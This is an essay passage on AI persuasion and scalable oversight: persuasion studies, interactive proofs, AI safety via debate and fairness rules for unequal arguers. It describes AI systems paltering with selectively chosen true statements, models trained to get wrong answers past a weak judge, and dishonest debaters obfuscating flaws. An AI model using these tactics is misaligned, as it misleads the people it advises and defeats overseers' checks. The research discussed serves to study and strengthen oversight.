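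It can be hard to tell the two apart during a conversation. GPT-4o slightly increased belief in conspiracy theories even when it was instructed to be accurate, and it did so mostly with true statements. Costello and colleagues call this "paltering", which means using true statements to create a false impression. A listener could check each statement and find nothing wrong, because the deception comes from which true statements are chosen.

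The bridge system has several million readings to choose from. It could probably find thirty reassuring ones for a bridge about to fall and thirty alarming ones for a sound bridge. If so, thirty readings it picks have a likelihood ratio close to 1, even though all are true. Thirty readings chosen at random would be far better evidence.

### AI against expert persuaders

The argument for epistemic learned helplessness applies only if some arguers are much stronger than their listeners. The most direct evidence about AI comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people.

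In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, before and after exchanging messages with a persuader. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was human or AI. A control group talked to an AI about something unrelated to politics. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

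| Experiment | Persuaders compared with AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Laypeople, including winners of a persuasion tournament, and 56 elite debaters | AI moved opinion 6.0 points further than the elite debaters did |
| 2 | 43 elite debaters with extra coaching | AI moved opinion 4.1 points further |
| 2 | AI limited to human speed and message length | Unlimited AI moved opinion 4.2 points further |
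| 3 | 19 professional canvassers | AI moved opinion 5.9 points further |
| 4 | 18 professional canvassers | AI raised the average donation by 21p, and the canvassers raised it by 7p |

The humans were experienced and had good reasons to try hard. The debaters had competed at world championships, chose their issues, prepared in advance and could win £1,000. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. Debaters still lost to the AI in the second experiment, even though the researchers had given them a tool to practise against it, review their own results and see what it would have said at important moments.

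Without limits, the AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters in the first experiment averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the same length and delay, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Its advantage over them therefore seems to come from how much it could write, rather than from choosing better words or understanding people better.

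The experiment changed speed and length together, so it can't show which mattered more. The website also prevented the human persuaders from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply, which may have slowed them down. Everyone was writing to strangers, so the result may not apply to conversations with a friend or a family doctor.

Most of the effect also wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations.

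An older model did less well in a more traditional contest. For *This House Debates AI* (2026), Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues held 100 Oxford-style debates between Llama 3.1 405B and 20 experienced human debaters. Five people judged each debate without knowing who the debaters were. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth out of 21 by average score. It generally scored higher than the humans for clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same for evidence, originality and how convincing it was.

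The model's age or the format may explain the difference between the two studies. In a debate, a trained opponent answers the model's claims in front of the judges, whereas participants in the persuasion experiments had to come up with their own answers. There were also only 100 debates, too few to rule out that the model was somewhat better or somewhat worse than the humans.

### More information or better argument?

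Winning an argument by presenting more relevant facts seems fair, just as it is fair for a historian to draw on a greater knowledge of history. In Hackenburg and colleagues' first two experiments, the unlimited AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation and the limited version about 12. Across all the groups of persuaders, human and AI, those who made more claims were more persuasive. The researchers suggest that such persuasion could leave the public better informed.

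Whether the advantage is fair depends partly on why the number of claims matters. The data don't show why. Each claim may move a listener a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one fact she cares about. In both cases she would be responding to reasons. But she may instead take the length of the list as a sign of a strong case, and then false claims would work as well as true ones.

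Some of the evidence points to this less flattering explanation. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were also hardly more likely to think that their partner had made things up when more of its claims were inaccurate. This isn't surprising, since 37 claims in a typical 14-minute conversation is roughly one every 23 seconds. Debaters call the tactic of deliberately making too many claims to check a "Gish gallop", after the creationist Duane Gish.

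Some models made more accurate claims than the humans did, and others made much less accurate ones. In an earlier and larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people in Britain. Automated fact-checking rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. At that rate, a conversation with 37 claims would contain about seven inaccurate ones.

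The most persuasive settings produced less accurate claims than average. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence made it more persuasive than telling it to use stories or appeal to the listener's moral values. But for one version of GPT-4o, this instruction cut the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. Under the most persuasive combination of settings, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate. Lying didn't seem to help in itself, since a model told to make up information was no more persuasive than one that wasn't. The errors look more like a side effect of making so many claims.

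The unfairness, then, comes mainly from the stronger party's ability to make claims faster than the weaker party can check them, and less from how much it knows. If the system gave the engineer 37 facts and a week to check them, its knowledge would mostly benefit her, but if she had only ten minutes before she had to sign the order, she would have little choice but to trust the system or ignore it.

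### Persuasion outside the laboratory

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI's success at persuading people in experiments has not carried over into politics. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of this, yet the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. One campaign had chatbots text voters, and only 1.7% of those voters replied. OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models covered five operations, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread.

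The election results are the weakest part of this case. Polls can be wrong for many reasons, and the Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements. Advertisements also differ from conversations. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model.

The text messages are a better test, but they mainly test whether AI can get people's attention. Between 10% and 20% of the voters who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, much longer than a typical conversation in the experiments. Out of 100,000 voters, that would be 170 to 340 people. The figures don't show whether the chatbot changed their minds.

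Tadepalli gives a similar explanation. People in experiments agree to pay attention, probably don't hold their opinions very strongly, and treat the AI as a trusted source by default. Simon also thinks attention is the main obstacle, and cites Zhongren Chen and colleagues, who estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with an LLM, compared with about $100 by traditional methods. That is a useful but modest saving for a campaign.

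This obstacle protects people from persuasion they didn't ask for, but it gives less protection to someone who goes to a chatbot for advice. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) found that models used persuasive strategies in virtually all the everyday conversations studied, including ones where persuasion wasn't necessarily called for. The models relied mostly on logic and numbers, which may make them seem impartial. The researchers studied what the models wrote, so their findings don't establish how often users change their minds as a result.

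The engineer is in much the same position as a participant in one of the experiments. She asked the system a question, she has reason to trust it, and she will read all four pages. The effect of a persuasive conversation mostly fades within a year, but that would be little help to her because she has to decide by evening.

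## How a weaker judge can check a stronger arguer

The engineer learns little from finding the system's four pages convincing, partly because the system chose what went into them. She could learn more by asking questions that it can answer reliably only if its claim is true. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have proved that a weak questioner can check some claims she could never work out herself, even without trusting whoever answers.

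### Interactive proofs

In *Computational Complexity*, Arora and Barak (2007) illustrate the idea with Marla, who says she can taste the difference between Coke and Pepsi. She turns her back while Arthur puts Coke in one unmarked cup and Pepsi in another, choosing at random which goes on the left. She tastes both and says which is which. If she is right 50 times in a row, Arthur should believe her, even if the drinks taste the same to him. Computer scientists call such an exchange an interactive proof, with Marla as the prover and Arthur as the verifier.

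The same method can prove that two graphs differ. A graph here is a set of numbered points, some of them joined by lines, and two graphs count as the same if renumbering the points turns one into the other. Six points joined in a ring and six points joined as two separate triangles both have six lines, with two at every point, but no renumbering turns the ring into the triangles. This is easy to see with six points and can be very hard with thousands. A prover can show that two graphs are the same by giving the renumbering. It is less obvious how to show that they differ, since failing to find a renumbering might only mean that nobody has looked hard enough. The verifier can proceed as follows:

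1. She secretly picks one of the two graphs at random.
2. She shuffles the numbers on its points and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover says which graph she started with.
4. If the answer is wrong, she rejects the claim. Otherwise she starts again with a new random choice.

If the graphs differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell which one the judge shuffled. If they are the same, a shuffled copy could equally have come from either, so the prover can only guess. A prover making a false claim therefore passes each round half the time, and passes 20 rounds about once in a million attempts (2²⁰ is 1,048,576).

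Since a prover with a true claim always passes, the likelihood ratio is over a million. The prover's intelligence doesn't change this figure, because nobody can deduce the result of a secret coin toss. By comparison, being convinced by Claude in the quiz experiment had a likelihood ratio of about 1.9.

The method fails if the prover can see which graph the verifier picked. More generally, Arora and Barak show that if the prover can predict all the verifier's questions, the conversation can prove nothing that a written proof couldn't, since the prover could have written out both sides in advance. But another protocol for the same problem works even though the prover sees each of the verifier's random choices as she makes it. Two different graphs without symmetries have twice as many renumbered versions between them as two copies of the same graph, so the prover can hit random targets set by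 the verifier more often if the graphs are different.

Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs let a verifier with limited time check the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with limited memory, however long the computer took. In his theorem, IP = PSPACE, the verifier's time and the computer's memory can each grow only polynomially, meaning as a fixed power of the length of the problem. The verifier can't check problems that need more memory than that. One problem it can check is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves. Examining every possible game could take longer than the age of the universe, but a prover who knew the answer could convince the verifier in a reasonable time.

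Shamir's proof turns the claim into a statement about polynomials. Two different polynomials of low degree have the same value at only a few points, so a false statement almost certainly fails at a point the verifier picks at random. The method requires a claim precise enough to turn into algebra, unlike "the bridge is safe enough to stay open."

The engineer can still use blind questions. If the system claims it can recognise a cracked girder from its strain readings, she can send it unlabelled readings from girders she has inspected and see whether it does better than chance. Success would show that it can recognise cracks, but not that this girder will last a month. With the graphs, by contrast, the prover's ability proves the claim, because nobody could have that ability if the claim were false.

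### Help from a stranger without a common language

An interactive proof deals with distrust, but it assumes that the parties understand each other. Juba and Sudan studied the opposite problem, in which a powerful party is willing to help but shares no language with the person who needs help (*Universal semantic communication I*, 2008; earlier draft, *Towards Universal Semantic Communication*, 2007).

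In their story, Bob has a hard problem, such as finding out whether his computer has a virus. Alice is an extraterrestrial who can solve it. She is helpful in the sense that someone with no more computing power than Bob could get the answer from her, whatever messages the two had already exchanged. But Bob doesn't know what her signals mean.

Bob tries interpretations one after another. Each is a short program that translates his questions into signals and Alice's signals into answers. He treats the translated Alice as the prover in an interactive proof. If he has misunderstood her, the proof will almost certainly fail, and he moves on to the next interpretation. If it succeeds, he has his answer. He can solve any problem covered by Shamir's theorem this way. For harder problems, Juba and Sudan showed that whatever method Bob uses, there is some helpful Alice with whom it fails. Without a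 way to check the answers, he can't tell a good interpretation from a bad one.

The search takes an enormous amount of time because the number of possible programs doubles with every extra bit of length. An interpretation 30 bits long is one of about a billion, and one 300 bits long is one of more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Juba and Sudan also proved that Bob can't avoid exponential running time in general, assuming that some problems in PSPACE are too hard for him to solve alone. A real visitor could presumably help by pointing at objects, but that would assume some shared habits.

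Juba and Sudan define success by whether Bob achieves his goal, not by whether he and Alice mean the same things. If Alice used "left" for right, "clockwise" for anticlockwise, and so on throughout her vocabulary, she and Bob might have a conversation that made sense to both without noticing the difference. In a follow-up, *Universal Semantic Communication II* (2009), they propose that communication without a common language is possible in general if the parties' goals are compatible and each can verify success. If the visitor's signals are supposed to lead the engineer to loose bolts, she can test each interpretation with a spanner, but if they are supposed to mean that the girder will last a month, she can't test that until the month is over.

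### Debate between equals

Many questions involve human judgement as well as calculation. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the example of a long legal contract written by an AI system. Every passage must be right by human standards, but reading them all would take too much effort. Shamir's method doesn't work here because nobody can write out human judgement as a formula.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes using a second powerful AI system to help a human judge check the first. Both systems see the same question and each gives an answer. They take turns making short statements, and the judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, but neither system has to defend a falsehood, since both may give the same answer. The debates are mainly meant for training. If developers reward the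 winner, the systems should learn to give answers that stand up to an equally able critic.

Counting prime numbers shows how a debate can be short even when the full argument is long. There are 25 primes below 100, but suppose Alice says 26. When Bob disputes this, she has to split her total between the two halves of the range. She says there are 15 below 50, which is right, and 11 from 50 to 99, which is one too many. Bob challenges the upper half, so she has to split that too, and he keeps challenging whichever half contains the extra prime. After about seven splits she has to claim that a single number, say 91, is prime, and the judge only has to check that 91 is 7 × 13. For the primes below a trillion, about 40 splits would be enough.

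Irving and colleagues proved that if both sides in a debate play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial time can get the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. Shamir showed that interactive proofs cover the same problems with only one arguer. But as Chen and colleagues explain, only the debate result still holds when some steps require human judgement.

The main assumption is that, in a debate, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues call this an empirical question, and ran a small test with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that could see only six pixels of each image. When those pixels were chosen at random, it identified 59.4% of the digits. Two other programs, which could see the whole image, then took turns choosing pixels to reveal. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong digit, which it had to name in advance. The honest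 program won for 88.9% of the images, even though its opponent could choose whichever wrong digit worked best. When the opponent didn't have to name a digit in advance, this fell to 74.4%.

The debaters also need to be about equally strong, since otherwise the stronger one could tell lies that its opponent couldn't expose. Two copies of the same system are equally strong but have the same blind spots, so neither will object to a mistake they share.

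### Flaws that nobody can find

In the debate about primes, Bob can always tell which half of the range contains the false count. In other debates, a dishonest debater may break an easy question into many hard claims, and the opponent may know that one of them is false without being able to say which. The AI researcher Beth Barnes described this obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that it also arose in Barnes's experiments, without anyone designing it.

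Suppose, for example, that Alice claims 8,051 is prime. A number that isn't prime must have a factor no larger than its square root, which here is just under 90, so Alice splits her claim into nine smaller ones: 8,051 has no factor from 2 to 9, none from 10 to 19, and so on up to 89. The first eight are true, but the last is false because 8,051 is 83 × 97.

Bob could find 83 in seconds. But suppose the number had hundreds of digits and Alice split her argument into a million ranges, only one of which contained a factor. Perhaps neither of them could find that factor. Bob could still know the argument was wrong, because quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without revealing its factors. But the rules require him to challenge a particular claim, and if he picked one at random, his chance of choosing the false one would be one in a million. In this case he could show the judge the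 quick test instead, but many questions have no such test.

The judge can't let Bob win just for saying that there must be a mistake somewhere, because Bob could say the same about a sound argument. Irving and colleagues had suggested letting each debater see the other's internal activity, which would make deliberate lies easy to discover. That wouldn't help here, because Alice doesn't know where the flaw is.

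### New rules for debate

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras avoided the problem in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) by making the debaters write out the whole argument, down to steps that a human could judge. An honest debater can then win with a reasonable amount of computation, even against an opponent that uses exponentially more, and the judge may need to check only one step. But the full argument has to be short enough to write. If a claim rests on 99 others, each of those on 99 more, and each of those on another 99, the bottom level alone contains about 970,000 claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare writing out the whole argument to making a programmer document how and why every piece of a program works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance.

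Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues first proposed in 2025, lets the debaters focus on smaller and smaller parts of an argument. Alice splits her claim as before, but Bob now gives each part a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then has to pick one part and say whether his probability is too high or too low, and they debate that next.

Suppose again that Alice's argument has a million parts and one hidden flaw. Bob can give each part a 99.9999% chance of being true, which is consistent with one being false. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is, so she can't point to any part where his figure is noticeably wrong, and she loses.

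But Bob could give the same figures if all million parts were true. Alice would then be right, but she could show only that he had underestimated each part by one in a million. The protocol can't distinguish the two cases, so it rejects both arguments. To win, an honest Alice needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. If she has one and can work out the answers to its parts, she can always win. If she is dishonest, an honest Bob can win on average with effort comparable to hers, whether or not her argument is stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the definition of stability in the July 2026 version, after three of them found an error in the main theorem.

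"On average" allows some false claims through. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) removed that weakness for the same class of problems. In the paper's example, everyone agrees to accept a claim if a majority of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice says that 66 of them meet that standard. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob doesn't need to know which ones, because if he picks one of the 66 at random to examine closely, he has at least a one-in-four chance of picking one she is wrong about.

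If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers pass, one false paper is enough to overturn her conclusion, and Bob's chance of finding it falls to one in 50. The rules therefore let him object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and if he does, she loses.

If each paper raises further questions, the same procedure applies to those. With a one-in-four chance at each of three levels, a single run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim. An honest and correct Alice never loses a run, so one loss exposes a false claim. After 300 runs, each ending in one human judgement, a false claim would have less than a 1% chance of surviving, whereas checking everything at the bottom level could take 970,000 judgements.

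This guarantee holds for each question, and honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also proved that no method that relies only on human judgements, without access to how humans reach them, can do substantially better. But the method assumes that an honest Alice can find an argument that isn't too sensitive, that everyone accepts the rule for combining its parts, and that the human answers at the bottom are right.

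The sensitivity rule would be awkward to apply to the bridge if the bridge is safe only when all forty of its critical members are sound, because one bad member would change the answer. Li and colleagues think people should be suspicious of such arguments when every step depends on fuzzy judgement. That is a good reason for the engineer not to accept the argument yet, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. She would have to get all forty members inspected, which is feasible for that number.

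Chen and colleagues question whether debate can rely on having two equally able systems, at least one of them truthful. They propose methods with a single prover, including one for conclusions that would hold even if a small share of the answers behind them, say up to 5%, were wrong. The verifier checks a random sample of the answers. If more than 5% are wrong, 90 checks would miss every error less than 1% of the time. Most of the mathematics is for ensuring that the prover hasn't changed the questions. No single-prover method can cover every case, because a conclusion that depends on every answer requires the verifier to check every answer.

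### Tests with weak judges

The theorems assume perfect or nearly perfect play and a judge who gets the small questions right, so they don't show how well debate works with real judges. Results up to 2024 were uneven, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) recount in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found smaller benefits on tasks where the judge could see everything. Some of the earlier success may therefore have come from debaters quoting the hidden text rather than exposing bad reasoning.

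In a study by Elasky and colleagues that hid nothing from the judge, one model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its answer, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. They compared this with letting the first model argue alone. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. The score is on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

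The critic helped when it was clearly better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked what it said. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the judge checked much less once there was a critic, and treated the critic's opinion as testimony to summarise. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The critic's opening statement provided almost all the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. This suggests an easy precaution for the engineer, who could ask an independent system for one critique of the forecast and then check the critique herself.

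A judge also has to withstand systems that learn its weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems by rewarding answers that a weaker model accepted. Without a critic, the trained model learned to get wrong answers accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The trained model's best accuracy was only slightly higher, at 74.7% instead of 72.6%, but that accuracy lasted through many more training steps, which matters because in most real uses nobody has an answer key to show when to stop training.

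The critic was limited to 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, its criticisms grew longer and longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge was biased towards long answers. Hackenburg and colleagues' human participants were also easier to persuade when the AI could write without a length limit. Kenton and colleagues think debaters trained without such restrictions would probably learn to exploit the judge, though a word limit can also keep a critic from explaining a real mistake clearly.

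*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest large test with people. Its 507 participants each chose between two statements, one of them true, on little-known scientific and technical subjects such as mirror life, and chose again after the experiment. Among those who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, the share who were right rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among those given a single adviser who argued for one answer, the share did not change significantly, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

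Debate helped, but 57.6% isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group had also started below 50%, which left it more room to improve. Combining several participants' answers in a confidence-weighted vote raised accuracy to 65.3%, but having participants discuss the debate with one another added nothing. Some AI judges improved and others got worse. For example, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

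Rhetoric can still mislead human judges in a debate. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that manipulative styles of argument shifted verdicts towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

### Values and claims without checkable parts

A judge can sometimes check a step without understanding its terms. If the visitor says that all vorrel girders bend before they break and that this girder is vorrel, the engineer can confirm that, if both claims are true, this girder will bend before it breaks. But she can't check whether it is vorrel. Irving and colleagues worry that sophisticated arguments will often depend on concepts the judge doesn't understand, and that people use many of their own concepts in ways nobody can formalise.

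Questions of value are difficult for a different reason, which is that the theorems take human judgement as the standard of correctness. If the engineer gave too little weight to six deaths, even a perfect debate would lead her to a conclusion that reflected that mistake. The visitor, which gives individual deaths no weight, would have no reason to accept her as the judge. Debaters could still correct her about how many people use the bridge, or point out that she closed another bridge last year for a smaller risk. Irving and colleagues ask whether debate could also move people away from mistaken moral sentiments, and suggest testing this on subjects where people's first answers are often biased.

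Some factual claims are also hard to check in parts. Suppose the system supports its forecast with a simulation of the next thirty days, including the frost and the traffic, in which the girder survives. The engineer could challenge any day and find nothing wrong, since a mild day is plausible. But if each day has an independent 50% chance of being mild, the chance of thirty mild days in a row is about one in a billion. A dishonest system could choose weather that looks reasonable on each day but is almost impossible over the whole month.

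An opponent could reply with another simulation, just as plausible day by day, in which the bridge falls. But a dishonest opponent could give the same reply to a fair forecast. The engineer could instead choose the random numbers for the weather herself, as the verifier does with the graphs. Irving and colleagues doubt this would work, because real systems probably couldn't learn to debate a simulation with fixed random numbers, especially if tiny changes had large effects.

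## Rules for a fair discussion and the power to contest

The methods for checking a stronger arguer are meant to produce the right answer. But the engineer could get the right answer about the girder and still have good reason to complain about the discussion, for example if the council had decided before she spoke.

### Three meanings of "fair"

People may call a discussion fair because both sides follow the same rules, because each has an equal chance to be heard and answered, or because the result follows the better reasons. A discussion can be fair in one of these ways and unfair in another.

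Identical rules can favour the faster side. Suppose the county lets the engineer and the system each raise as many objections as they like, gives the other side an hour to reply, and treats any unanswered objection as conceded. The engineer raises the rust, and the system answers in a second. The system raises 400 objections to closing the bridge. At five minutes each, she can answer only 12 in the hour. The other 388 count as conceded, though she might have refuted most of them if she had had the 33 hours needed to answer all 400.

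Limiting each side to 12 objections would give a person arguing with an AI system a more equal chance to be heard. But the system could draft ten thousand objections and send the 12 she was least likely to be able to answer, so the side with the better reasons might still lose.

An unfair discussion can also reach the right result. If the girder is sound, a council that ignored the engineer and kept the bridge open would have made the right decision. She would still have a complaint, and drivers would have reason to share it, because she might be right the next time the council ignored her.

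The philosopher John Rawls distinguished procedures that guarantee a fair result from procedures that only aim at one. If one person cuts a cake and the other chooses first, the cutter has a reason to make the pieces equal. A criminal trial aims to convict the guilty and nobody else, but no rules of evidence can guarantee that. An argument about a girder is like a trial in this respect, so the county can't judge its rules by a single result. It has to consider how often the rules lead to good decisions and whether each side could make its case.

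### Habermas and Alexy on discourse

Habermas thought that people who argue seriously have to presuppose certain conditions, even though no real discussion fully meets them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* lists the four most important:

- Nobody who could make a relevant contribution is excluded.
- Everyone has an equal chance to contribute.
- Participants mean what they say.
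- Only the strength of the reasons moves people to agree or disagree, and not coercion or inducements.

The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy set out similar conditions as explicit rules in 1978, and Habermas adopted them. Anyone who can speak and act may take part. Anyone may question any claim, introduce any claim, and express their attitudes, wishes and needs. No one may use coercion to stop others from exercising these rights. Alexy also included rules against contradicting oneself and against asserting what one doesn't believe.

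Most of these rules don't assume equal ability. The engineer can question the forecast without being able to produce a better one. But an equal chance to contribute is much less useful to someone who can't think of the right objection in time.

Habermas's ideal partly assumes this problem away. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only people with unlimited time and complete knowledge could fully meet his test for moral norms, so he asks real participants to consider only the consequences they can foresee. With unlimited time, the engineer could answer all 400 objections and the system's speed would give it no advantage, but she has only until evening. If she concedes because she has run out of time, she can still object under the fourth condition, since the strength of the reasons didn't move her.

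Habermas also held that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in rational discourse. This principle applies to the county's policy on how much risk justifies closing a bridge, but not to the forecast, which is a factual claim. The policy affects drivers and ambulance patients, and neither the engineer nor the system can agree to it for them. In his early work, Habermas criticised technocracy for treating goals such as security as objective necessities, so that nobody debates what kind of security people want. The county would make this mistake if it let the system choose an acceptable number of deaths as though that were part of the forecast.

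### The pragma-dialectical rules

The Dutch argumentation theorists Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed a more detailed code called pragma-dialectics. They treated argument as a way to resolve a difference of opinion by testing whether a standpoint survives criticism. The table paraphrases their ten rules and adds what a party needs to benefit from each.

| Rule | What it requires | What a party needs to benefit from it |
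|---|---|---|
| Freedom | Don't stop the other party from stating or doubting a standpoint | Time to speak |
| Burden of proof | Defend your standpoint if asked | The ability to ask |
| Standpoint | Attack only the standpoint the other party really holds | The ability to notice a distortion of one's own view |
| Relevance | Defend a standpoint only with arguments about it | The ability to notice a change of subject |
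| Unexpressed premise | Don't disown your unstated premises or invent the other party's | The ability to see what an argument assumes |
| Starting point | Don't misrepresent what both parties have accepted | A good memory or a record |
| Argument scheme | Use suitable kinds of argument and apply them correctly | Knowledge of the subject |
| Validity | Use reasoning that is valid once any missing premises are supplied | The ability to follow each step |
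| Closure | Withdraw a standpoint if its defence fails, and withdraw doubt if it succeeds | The ability to find a flaw if there is one |
| Usage | Speak clearly and interpret the other party carefully | A shared vocabulary |

The engineer can use the first two rules no matter how clever the system is, and a transcript would make up for her weaker memory. The closure rule depends much more on equal ability. If she can't find a flaw in the system's four pages, she seems obliged to give up her doubts, even though her failure to find one is very weak evidence that the forecast is right.

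A defender of the rule could reply that a defence succeeds only if it obeys the other nine rules, so an argument with a hidden fallacy hasn't succeeded. But both parties may be unaware of the fallacy. When the parties are very unequal, it would be safer to require the weaker one only to admit that she has no answer, not to stop doubting.

Van Eemeren and Grootendorst recognised that their rules weren't enough, so in 1993, with Sally Jackson and Scott Jacobs, they added "higher-order" conditions. Some concern the participants' attitudes and abilities, and others concern their social circumstances, including differences in power. The code therefore describes how people would argue if these conditions were met, and leaves open what to do when they aren't.

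A skilled arguer can also misuse the rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Argumentation* reports criticism of how philosophers use fallacy labels. The system could accuse the engineer of a fallacy each time she put something loosely. She might then spend the afternoon defending her wording instead of discussing the rust.

### Correcting for inequality

The simplest correction is to limit the stronger party's speed and length. This has some experimental support. The AI that out-persuaded elite debaters lost its advantage over coached debaters when researchers held it to human speed and length. But a short message may leave out a fact the engineer needs. The limit also applies only to what the system sends, so it could use the whole delay to test thousands of drafts against its model of her.

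The county could instead put the burden of proof on the stronger side, so that the bridge closes unless the system shows that the bridge is safe. This protects her if the discussion ends without a clear answer. But if the system only has to persuade her, the burden gives her little protection, because the system is best at persuading people. She would be better protected if it had to produce evidence that she or someone else could check.

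A heavy burden of proof also leads to more unnecessary closures. On the earlier figures, the engineer should keep the bridge open once she is about 80% sure that the forecast already accounts for the rust. If the county required her to be 95% sure and she was only 90% sure, she would have to close it, even though more deaths would be expected from the longer ambulance route than from a collapse.

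Courts have long had to deal with unequal opponents. The European Court of Human Rights requires "equality of arms", meaning that each side must have a reasonable opportunity to present its case without a substantial disadvantage. In 1990 McDonald's sued two campaigners, Helen Steel and David Morris, over a leaflet. English libel law required them to prove that the leaflet was true, and they couldn't get legal aid. They mostly represented themselves through 313 days in court, with about 130 witnesses and 40,000 pages of documents, and lost on many points. In 2005 the European court ruled that the lack of legal aid had made the trial unfair. It held that applying the same court rules to both sides wasn't enough, though it didn't demand complete equality.

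For the engineer, the equivalent of a lawyer would be an independent expert or a second AI system that looked for faults in the forecast. A weak judge can benefit from a debate between strong parties, but the engineer may be no better able to check her advocate's claims than those of the first system. If the advocate is a similar model, it may also share the first system's mistakes. An advocate also costs money, so the county might provide one for decisions about cracked girders but not for those about potholes.

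Disclosure of aims would help her in a different way. If she knew that the system's supplier earned a bonus for every day a road stayed open, she would look harder at how the system had chosen its evidence. European law currently requires less. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), since 2 August 2026 providers of chatbots and similar systems have had to make sure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This requirement does not cover the system's aims.

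Disclosure can also backfire. In experiments that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. When these advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. A system's stated aims may also differ from what produces its output, so the engineer would want to see the contract and the instructions in addition to asking the system.

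Finally, she could have a right to stop the discussion and consult others. Similarly, EU consumers can usually cancel a purchase from a doorstep seller within 14 days, because the seller may have surprised or pressured them into agreeing. Outsiders may also notice something both parties missed.

The harm done by a pause depends on whether the bridge is open or closed in the meantime. The system's side gets what it wants during the discussion if the bridge stays open, and the engineer's side does if it closes. If the longer ambulance route causes one extra death a year, as estimated earlier, closing the bridge for a day would cause about 0.003 deaths on average. That is a small risk to take for a second opinion, but a party that benefited from the delay could keep asking for another day.

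### Discounting an argument because of its source

All these corrections assume that the more able party has too much influence, but people can also give it too little. A councillor might throw away the system's four pages because a machine wrote them, or refuse to hear the visitor because of how it looks.

*Argumentative Injustice* (Bondy, 2010) adapts Fricker's idea of testimonial injustice to argument. According to Bondy, a listener commits argumentative injustice by giving an argument too much or too little credibility because of the arguer's social identity. As a remedy, Bondy recommends "metadistrust", which means distrusting one's own inclination to trust or distrust members of stereotyped groups. An earlier version, *When Reasons Don't Work* (Bondy, 2009), describes the remedy as an indirect kind of "affirmative action" for evaluating arguments.

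Bondy was writing about people, so the idea needs some changes to fit an artificial system. If the system has no interests, the councillor hasn't wronged it by throwing its pages away, but he may have wronged the drivers and patients who depend on the council to consider the evidence. The visitor presumably has interests, so the councillor could wrong it too. Giving a system too much credibility because computers seem objective is the same mistake in the opposite direction.

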